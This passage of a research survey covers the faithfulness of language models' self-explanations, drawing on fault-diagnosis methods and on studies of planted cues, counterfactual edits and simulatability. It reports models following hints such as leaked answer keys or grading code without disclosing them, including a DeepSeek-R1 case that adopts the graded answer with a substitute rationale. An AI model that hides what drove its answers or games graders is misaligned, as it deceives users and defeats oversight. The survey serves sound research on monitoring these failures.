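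Large effects are much easier to find. With 30 runs of each version, a fall from 90% to 20% has a standard error of only 9 points, so there would be little doubt that it was real. Claims like N, that a factor played no part, are harder to test. To show that the postcode shifts a rate near 50% by less than 10 points, the experimenter would need nearly 200 runs of each version, even if the measured difference were zero.

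If the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, and its provider reveals token probabilities, the experimenter can read the rejection rate from those probabilities instead of sampling answers. Miller recommends this where possible, but it doesn't work for a model that writes a chain of thought, since the answer then depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

More runs of one application also give little information about others. For a claim about how the model treats applicants in general, 30 runs on each of ten applications are not 300 independent results. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error three times as large. After a few runs of each application, adding new applications is usually better than repeating the old ones.

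### Faults that come and go

The original General Diagnostic Engine excluded intermittent faults. De Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* describes them as among the most common and most difficult faults in cars and printers. For example, a worn printer roller may grip the paper 99 times and slip once.

His solution gives each part a probability p that it is faulty and a probability g that, if faulty, it still works correctly on a given occasion. A correct reading then makes a fault less likely without ruling it out. In one of his circuits, a wrong output could come from any of three parts, which are equally likely to be faulty and each have g = 0.9. If the engineer measures the output of one part and finds it correct, the probability that this part is faulty falls from 0.333 to 0.310, since a faulty part would pass that check nine times out of ten. After ten correct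 readings, the probability is 0.148.

In simulations on four standard circuits, de Kleer's program needed an average of 2.7 to 5.5 measurements to find a persistent fault, but 29 to 106 to find an intermittent one, and it still chose the wrong part 7% to 9% of the time. Language models are cheap to run, so repeating a test a hundred times may be practical for a loan application, but less so for an agent that works for hours on each task.

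The analogy with language models is imperfect because a model can give a surprising answer even if every claim in its explanation is true and every edit is clean. In de Kleer's circuits, a sound part always works and measurements are never wrong, so one bad output still proves that something is faulty. The automatic editor fits the analogy better because, like a worn roller, it may have a fault that spoils only some of its work.

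Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, distinguish diagnosis over multiple observations, in which a part is either faulty throughout or working throughout, from temporal diagnosis, in which its state can change. Testing an explanation of one decision would need both, because whether R is true doesn't change between experiments, but the editor may fail on one edit and not on the next.

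De Kleer's method needs a value for g, which engineers seldom know. *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2009) presents Barinel, a program that estimates g from the results. Barinel records which parts each run used and whether the run succeeded. If a suspected part was used in three successful runs and one failed run, the probability of those results is g³(1 − g), which is highest at g = ¾, so Barinel uses that value. For a candidate with several faulty parts, it finds the combination of values that makes the results most probable. It then ranks the candidates.

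Abreu and colleagues tested Barinel on eight C programs with one to five faults, measuring how much of the code a programmer would inspect in vain. Barinel did best or tied for best in 20 of 24 comparisons. On the largest program, with five faults, a programmer would inspect 7.4% of the code in vain, compared with 34.3% using an older method that assumes persistent faults. In two of the four exceptions, nearly every failing run involved all the faulty parts, so Barinel had little basis for separating them and the older method did better.

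An experimenter could estimate rejection rates for rival accounts of a model in the same way, instead of inventing figures like 20% and 90%. But each account would then get the rates that suit it best, which would help vague claims the most.

### Strategies for choosing measurements

Sequential diagnosis is now the name for choosing measurements one at a time until a single diagnosis is clearly the most probable. Minimum entropy is one of several strategies for choosing them. A simpler strategy, split-in-half, ignores probabilities and picks the measurement that will rule out half the known diagnoses whatever the result.

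In *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis*, Rodler and Schmid (2018) compared seven strategies and random choice on four faulty knowledge bases. They varied whether the starting probabilities were helpful, uninformative or misleading. In these preliminary results, no strategy was always best, and the worst sometimes needed more than three times as many measurements as the best.

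Minimum entropy did well when the starting probabilities were a good guide, but did badly when they were misleading. With misleading probabilities, random choice needed the fewest measurements in 8 of 12 scenarios. Split-in-half was never among the best methods, but misleading probabilities hardly affected it.

Large systems have too many diagnoses to list, so programs usually choose measurements using a few of the most probable ones. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis* (Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, 2011) presents the Sequoia debugger, which does this for multiple and intermittent faults, using a subset that covers almost all of the probability. In *Do We Really Sample Right in Model-Based Diagnosis?*, Rodler and Elichanova (2020) point out that a sample of only the most probable diagnoses is biased. They compared it with five alternatives, including a random sample. The most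 probable diagnoses worked best in more scenarios than any single alternative did, but in most scenarios at least one alternative worked better. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

The loan example is small enough to avoid most of these problems. The two minimal diagnoses, {E} and {R, N}, predict opposite answers to either hand edit, so either experiment separates them whatever the starting probabilities. With ten claims and several auxiliary assumptions, the choice of experiment would depend much more on numbers that nobody has measured.

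### Where the starting probabilities would come from

For hardware, the starting probabilities come from the manufacturer or from service records, as de Kleer, Do and colleagues (2008) note in *A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities*. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) puts them at about 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Two independent faults then have a probability of around 10⁻²⁰, so engineers can usually ignore double faults. In the loan example, two false claims have a joint probability of 0.06, not far below the 0.1 for a single fault in the editor. Preferring the smallest diagnosis is therefore reasonable for circuits but unsafe for explanations.

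The starting probability for the editor matters a great deal:

| Starting chance that E is wrong | Editor at fault, after the two results | At least one claim wrong, after the two results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The editor's error rate is the easiest of the three to measure, because someone can read a few hundred edited applications and count the spoiled ones. If the editor is wrong 1% of the time, the same two results become mainly evidence against the explanation rather than against the editor.

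For the claims themselves, the closest equivalent to service records would be a large set of tested explanations from the same model on similar tasks, sorted by type of claim. Published error rates, such as those for Kamalov's dementia reports, could be a rough starting point, but there is little reason to expect the same rates when a model explains its own loan decisions. The model's stated confidence in its explanation would be another self-explanation, so it would need testing too.

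The reasoning can also become circular. If researchers use an automatic editor to estimate how often claims like R are false, and count every failed prediction as a false claim, they will also count the editor's mistakes. They will then set the starting probability that R is false too high, and blame the explanation too often in later diagnoses. At least some of the records need to come from edits that a person has checked.

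### When claims fail together

Treating R and N as independent is convenient but doubtful. If the model rejected the applicant because of the postcode and would have done so at any income, both claims are false for the same reason. More generally, a model that makes up one reason may well make up others.

If R is still false 30% of the time and N 20%, but both are false together 15% of the time instead of 6%, {R, N} becomes the most probable candidate after the two automatic edits, with probability 0.57. The probability that the editor is at fault drops from 0.65 to 0.43. Researchers would need records of whole explanations to estimate how often claims are false together, because separate error rates for each type of claim don't show this.

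Parts can also be harmless separately but cause trouble together. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu's *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* gives the example of a candy bar packing line. One machine leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper, which no customer would mind, but the next machine has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the rip and ruins the bar. Repairing either machine solves the problem.

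Edits to a prompt could interact similarly. Raising an applicant's income and deleting the employer's name might each be harmless, but an application with a high income and no employer could look fraudulent. An experimenter who checked each edit separately would miss this problem.

The number of possible diagnoses grows very quickly when every combination is allowed, so Kuhn and colleagues start by assuming a single persistent fault and no interactions. They drop an assumption only when the results contradict it. Suppose a job that uses machines A and B fails, one that uses B and C succeeds, and one that uses A alone succeeds. Persistent faults in individual machines can't explain all three results. Either a fault comes and goes, or A and B fail only when used together. Running A and B together several more times would help to show which, since a persistent interaction should cause a failure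 every time.

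## Do explanations mention what changed the answer?

Most published tests of self-explanations are simpler than the loan experiments. An experimenter edits one thing in the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the edit. An omission counts against the explanation only under the completeness assumption, and researchers disagree about whether that assumption is fair.

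### Inserting a word

The counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* uses short classification tasks. In one, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One item pairs a description of a musician in a black suit with "A tall person in a suit". The model chose "neither". After a program added "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model chose "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The word "blue" changed the answer but does not appear in the explanation, so the explanation fails the test.

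Atanasova and colleagues trained small language models to produce answers and explanations, then inserted words into the input text, some random and some chosen by another trained model. A model failed an item if any insertion changed its answer and the explanation didn't mention the inserted word. The worst model on each of three datasets failed 37% to 59% of the items. The researchers caution that these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. Trying more insertions tends to find more failures, since one is enough to fail an item. The researchers also accept that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text.

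Their other test checks the reasons that a model did give. One model answered that people talking outside a building were not necessarily having a chat before going in to work, because people can talk without having a chat. The researchers turned this reason into a new item, pairing "People are talking" with "They are having a chat", and the model answered that the first sentence implied the second. This answer contradicts the model's own explanation, so the result doesn't depend on the completeness assumption. On a dataset about common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed this test.

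### Weighing the size of the change

A model could always pass the word-insertion test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that would include the inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this loophole and also object that the test counts a word as influential only if it changes the top answer. When there are two possible answers, a word that raises the probability of one from 49% to 51% counts, but a word that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although the second shift is 24 times as large.

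Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures a word's influence by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's answer probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x. The two shifts above have distances of 0.02 and 0.48. The score for a whole set of edits is the correlation between influence and mention:

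CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √( Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² )

- Iᵢ is the distance for edit i.
- Mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't.
- Ī and M̄ are the averages over all edits.

The score is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than harmless ones. Copying the question earns no credit, because it mentions both equally often. The two tests can give very different impressions of the same model, as these results for Llama 2 70B show:

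| Dataset | Influential words left unmentioned (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (spotting the absurd sentence) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA ranks first on the older test. But explanations for ECQA tend to repeat much of the question, so a word's appearance in one is only weak evidence that the word affected the answer.

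The correlation also depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of the words that don't, and we score influence as yes or no. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.6. If only one in a hundred does, the correlation drops to about 0.15, although the explanations are just as informative. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a score that uses the two percentages directly and combines them over explanations of different lengths. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models did better on every measure.

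Even a large model can give an explanation that omits what changed its answer. Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It answered with 99.8% confidence that the text left this open. After an edit made the building "greyish", it answered with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implied it. A sensible explanation could hardly cite the building's colour, which caused the change but is no reason for the answer. But the sweeping was also in the original text, so it can't fully explain the new answer.

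Random insertions often produce odd sentences like this one, even though Siegel and colleagues used a language model to discard the 80% that made the least sense. Their detector also checks only for the inserted word or a form of it, so it would miss a synonym.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends both tests to models that answer questions about images. An editing program removes one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and a language model checks whether the explanations mention it. The yes-or-no score was often almost perfect, but an explanation can fail that test only when the answer changes, so the score is high whenever changes are rare. The correlational test revealed that explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal shifted the probabilities a great deal, and mentioned one whose removal barely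 changed them.

Explanations written after the answer tracked these shifts better than chains of thought written before it, although only the chains of thought could have influenced the answer. To check the effect of the editing itself, the researchers also ran photographs through the program without removing anything, which shifted the answers less than removing an object did. They judged 88% of the edits and their descriptions correct in a sample of 141 examples.

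### From words to concepts

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted biases that people could recognise as biases. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they arranged the answers to worked examples in a suggestive pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the bias. Even the sceptical essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the naive view that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

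In another experiment, Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people from a test for social bias and added weak evidence about each person. Models could then choose according to a stereotype and cite the evidence as their reason.

In such experiments, the researchers have to know which bias to look for. *Walk the Talk?*, which supplied the earlier figures on medical exam questions, uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and to write versions in which one concept changes. Each concept then gets two scores:

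- *Causal effect*: how far the model's answer probabilities move when the concept changes, averaged over the alternative values.
- *Explanation-implied effect*: the proportion of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer.

The correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question measures how faithful the explanations are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)), measures how far the probabilities move from P to Q.

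In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman. The model chose B in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose A, now the woman, in 70%. The formula gives this swap an effect of 0.70 ln (0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln (0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is zero, because the explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

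Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Turpin's questions about pairs of people, they found the hidden social bias without a test designed for it, and also found that explanations hid the influence of safety measures. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, had the most faithful explanations on this task. This doesn't fit the trend Siegel and colleagues found, but three models are too few to refute it.

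The method assumes that the second model can change one concept without disturbing the others, which is difficult if, say, a candidate's age and experience are correlated. It also assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset, so that it can work with few samples per question.

### Planted cues in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, have plenty of room to mention an influence. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether they do so. They added planted cues of six kinds to multiple-choice questions:

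- the user's own opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square beside the right option in worked examples, and beside one option in the real question
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a piece of code for grading the answer
- a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. According to Young, the chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

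Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and similar cues, each pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the cue in between 39.7% of these cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and the rate was not strongly related to the number of parameters. Models acknowledged the cue in 79% of cases when it involved unauthorised access, 54% when it was a professor's opinion and 36% when it was their own supposed earlier answer.

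People who see only the final response learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. In medicine, three widely used closed models, whose parameters are not public, also readily followed planted cues without acknowledging them. Rearranging the answer options had little effect on these models.

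*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini, and found that all of them still followed wrong cues to some extent. An automated system developed at Redwood Research ran the experiments. Anthropic's reports on its newer models had suggested that tests like Chen's no longer worked, because the models hardly used the cues. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong cues most often, but they rarely mentioned the cues. For many of the newer models, though, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out a mention that the original contained.

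All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a cue when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap arose partly because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without help, and the test then wrongly counts the cue as the cause. Removing the questions on which this happened cut the gap to 19 points. Studies that plant only wrong cues may therefore overestimate how often models disclose influences in general.

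Wrong cues do make it easier to tell what changed the answer. *CRoS* (2026) uses them only on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, because a model can pick the cued option of a multiple-choice question by chance.

### What counts as a mention

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues in 39% of cases in Chen's study but in 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit and the model may have changed in the meantime, but the way of detecting a mention also makes a large difference. To measure this, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 cases:

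| Detector | Chains of thought it accepted |
|---|---|
| Searching for set phrases | 74.4% |
| Searching for set phrases, then asking three language models about the rest | 82.6% |
| Asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the cue was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. The combined detector accepted 97.3% of these chains of thought, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 53.9%. They disagreed on 885 cases, and Claude rejected the chain of thought in 883 of them. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, so the disagreement was about whether the model had relied on the professor's opinion or only noted it. The choice of detector also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined detector and seventh under Claude.

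A better judge would not settle every case. In one transcript from the Redwood study, DeepSeek-R1 is asked what a hospital should do about a competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. Its reasoning repeatedly favours option C, respecting her refusal, but also mentions that the grading code expects B. It discusses going along with the code, then ends on C. The final answer is B, with a new argument for appointing a legal guardian and no mention of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the chain of thought had acknowledged the cue, since the model's own reasoning favoured C. Claude 3 Opus judged that it hadn't, because the model had argued against using the code. Both accounts fit the text. The chain of thought discloses the cue, but the reasons given in the final answer almost certainly didn't produce that answer.

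### Omissions without a planted cue

Few real prompts contain a leaked answer key. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that each planted-cue test applies to only one task or shortcut, so researchers have to design a new test for every setting. The differences between Young's six types also suggest that results for one kind of cue may not apply to others.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They asked 15 leading models of the time whether one place is south of another, among other questions, then swapped the two places, so one answer should be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always said correctly that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they lie in different hemispheres.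 When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also said no in 63% of its responses. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
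- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned at least 5 points towards yes or towards no.
- The question it did worse on was one where that lean would produce the wrong answer.

The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are shares of all pairs, most of which the model handled without trouble, so they are not comparable with the 25% and 39% from the planted-cue studies, which were shares of the answers that a cue had changed. When the researchers collected more responses from the models with the lowest rates, about three-quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

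The researchers accept that reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, in which case each chain of thought could accurately describe a different line of reasoning. They consider this less likely than a leaning towards "no", partly because they found signs of that leaning inside the network before the reasoning began.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that influence language models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but that the models rarely mention. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises a factor and one that removes it. The program reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model being tested cites it in at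 most 30% of the responses where the decision differed.

Across seven models, the search found both known biases concerning gender and race and new ones, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed. For two applications with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

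An average effect of 3.7 points is good evidence that the model is biased, but weaker evidence that religion affected the decision on any one applicant. The model gave only one response to each version, and some borderline decisions would have changed anyway. The conclusion that the model is biased depends on more decisions changing in one direction than in the other. An explanation that doesn't mention religion could therefore be complete for most applicants, even though the explanations taken together leave out a bias.

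### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava, who distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, tested three small models with planted cues. At least 80% of the chains of thought behind a changed answer left out the cue. The researchers then generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

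Here n is the number of responses that switched to the cued answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More explanations hardly helped when the cue was in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because the models can mention a cue but often don't.

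But a user normally sees one explanation, not 16. If a model mentions a cue only 13% of the time, it has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A model can therefore score high even if most of its explanations leave out the cue.

A stronger argument is Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a cue can influence the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might leave the cue out because sentences in a chain of thought usually help it reach the answer, and mentioning the cue may not. The written steps might then be ones the model actually used, with the cue influencing which steps it took.

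If so, models should reveal a cue when they need written reasoning to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It examined 21,272 responses in which the cue, such as a puzzle whose solution gave the answer, was too complicated to use without written steps. Only three responses plausibly neither mentioned the cue nor showed the model's working. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the cues, and this may also have encouraged models to mention them. Dhoot tested 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* and found that complex cues had little influence on them, but that they followed simple cues well above the baseline rate without saying so.

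These results are reassuring about elaborate schemes, which a model would probably have to work out in writing, but less so about a loan applicant's religion, which can influence a decision without any calculation. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that leaving out such an influence undermines oversight whether or not the model is deliberately hiding it. Barez and colleagues add that unfaithfulness follows identifiable patterns and is not just an occasional anomaly. A bank that reads explanations to check for discrimination needs to know whether religion affected the decision, so it matters little to the bank whether an explanation that omits religion is called unfaithful or only incomplete.

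An explanation that leaves out religion may also contain a false claim. If the model wrote that the applicant's debts made approval impossible, but approved an applicant with the same finances in the other version, that is evidence against its claim. The tests in this section mostly record only whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer.

Models can be trained to mention more reliably what changed their answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to predict which inserted words would change their answers. The predictions became fairly accurate, with a correlation of over 0.66, but the models still struggled to name those words in their explanations. An omission therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information. The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning an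 insertion if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it hadn't. This raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but poorly to other kinds of edit. Training Llama 3.1 8B on random words made it slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training it on opinions didn't help with random words. Qwen3 8B showed no clear transfer in either direction.

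## Do explanations help an observer predict the model?

An explanation can mention whatever changed the model's answer and still mislead, for instance by also giving false reasons. Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. If people who have read it predict those answers better than people who haven't, they must have learned something from it about how the model produces its answers. Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation improves these predictions. With this test, the experimenter doesn't have to decide whether an omission makes an explanation false, because omissions and false reasons both count against it if they lead readers to wrong predictions.

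### From an explanation to a prediction

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this idea to explanations in ordinary language. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then either guesses how the model will answer a different question or replies that the explanation doesn't settle it. An explanation is precise if the guesses match the model's real answers, and general if it also shows how the model deals with new inputs. A vague explanation isn't general because it predicts nothing.

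Accurate guesses don't prove that the explanation helped. If a model approves nine loan applications out of ten, a reader who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time without any explanation. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did this with both people and language models as readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used only language models, and turned the comparison into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

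NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

- A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation.
- A₁ is the share of correct predictions with it.

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, NSG is 0.05/0.20, or 25%, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. A score of zero means they made no difference, and a negative score means they misled readers.

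### Which related questions to ask

The score depends heavily on the choice of related questions. Inserting random words often produces nonsense, and a question too far from the original tests something other than the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the 2023 paper, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. An observer can't tell from this explanation whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't cover the weight of a dollar bill.

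Mayne and colleagues therefore looked for related questions in real data. They turned each record in seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The related question came from another record that differed in at most two features, for example a patient with the same profile except for age and cholesterol. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models served as readers.

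Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size.

No explanation could have removed every prediction error, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models many times to estimate the highest NSG an observer could reach by always predicting the most likely answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of that limit in each case.

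Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction. Explanations were highly misleading in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen model. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two records differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex, race or age. In preliminary tests, explanations were more helpful when the model expressed more confidence in its answer, so this confidence might eventually help to set starting probabilities for a diagnosis.

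Even a false explanation can raise NSG. Suppose a model decides applications by postcode but cites income. Postcode and income are often correlated in real records, so a reader who believes the explanation may still predict the model's decisions correctly when both factors differ between applicants. To tell the two factors apart, an experimenter needs to change only one of them in an application.

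### Models misjudge what would change their answers

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave each model the harder task of editing an input so that the model would have given the opposite answer. A doctor might use such an explanation to learn how much lower a patient's blood pressure would have to be for the model to stop predicting heart disease.

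To check the edits, the researchers had to know where each model's predictions changed. They built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features, such as 1,920 combinations of age and education, and collected the model's prediction for each combination. They could then find the smallest edit that would reverse any prediction and compare it with the edit the model proposed.

When the researchers asked for any edit that would work, the models usually changed too much. OpenAI's o3 always reversed its prediction, but its edits to the heart disease data were larger than necessary by an average of half the span of the dataset. When asked to edit a house so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases.

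When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across seven models and three datasets, the models found the smallest successful edit 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% without that request.

These failures seem to occur because the models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly addressed what it would answer itself, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers can't explain most of the failures. When the researchers reworded one prediction task in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed with every wording. Difficulty comparing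 the sizes of edits can't explain the failures either, since o3 compared them perfectly in a separate test.

These results are compatible with the positive findings on NSG, because a model can correctly report that blood pressure counted against a patient even if it can't identify the exact value at which its prediction would change. But they matter for the loan example, where the experimenter could ask the model to name an income that would no longer count as low. If the model named too small a figure, it might reject the edited application even if income was the reason for the original rejection. It is safer for the experimenter to choose a generous amount or test several.

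### CHIVE, an automated investigator

The closest existing practice to diagnosis starts from odd behaviour instead of from an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues present CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and runs experiments to discover the cause. It works in four steps:

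1. *Sample.* The model under study responds to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. *Investigate.* The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
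4. *Verify.* A judge, also a language model, scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. CHIVE keeps investigations that score at least 8.

Karvonen and colleagues also run a cheaper version to produce training data, with 10 responses per experiment and a slightly lower passing score.

One investigation concerned a piece of code that Gemma-3-27B had to explain. The code contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma stated that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which has no effect on what the code does, Gemma got it wrong in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

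| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains the parameters | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming either parameter removed most of the errors, so the two names misled Gemma mainly in combination. With the bank's classifier, by contrast, either of the applicant's two grounds for rejection was enough on its own, so no single edit changed the decision.

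The investigator also tested rival explanations. The errors persisted without the surrounding code, so that code wasn't the cause. Another hypothesis was that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug to seem helpful. The investigator called this refuted because Gemma still got the range wrong in 43% of responses when asked to look for bugs. But that is half the original rate, so reluctance to point out the bug could still have caused some of the errors. The request may also have lowered the rate just by making Gemma read the code more carefully.

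Karvonen and colleagues trust only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably wrong in part or miss a cause. From each investigation they derive up to four claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims in between, such as the one about the 44-point drop when Gemma had to look for bugs.

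With 30 responses to each version, chance is very unlikely to produce a difference of 50 points. The "false" labels are less reliable, because if an edit really lowered the rate from 80% to 50%, the measured change would be 15 points or less about one time in ten.

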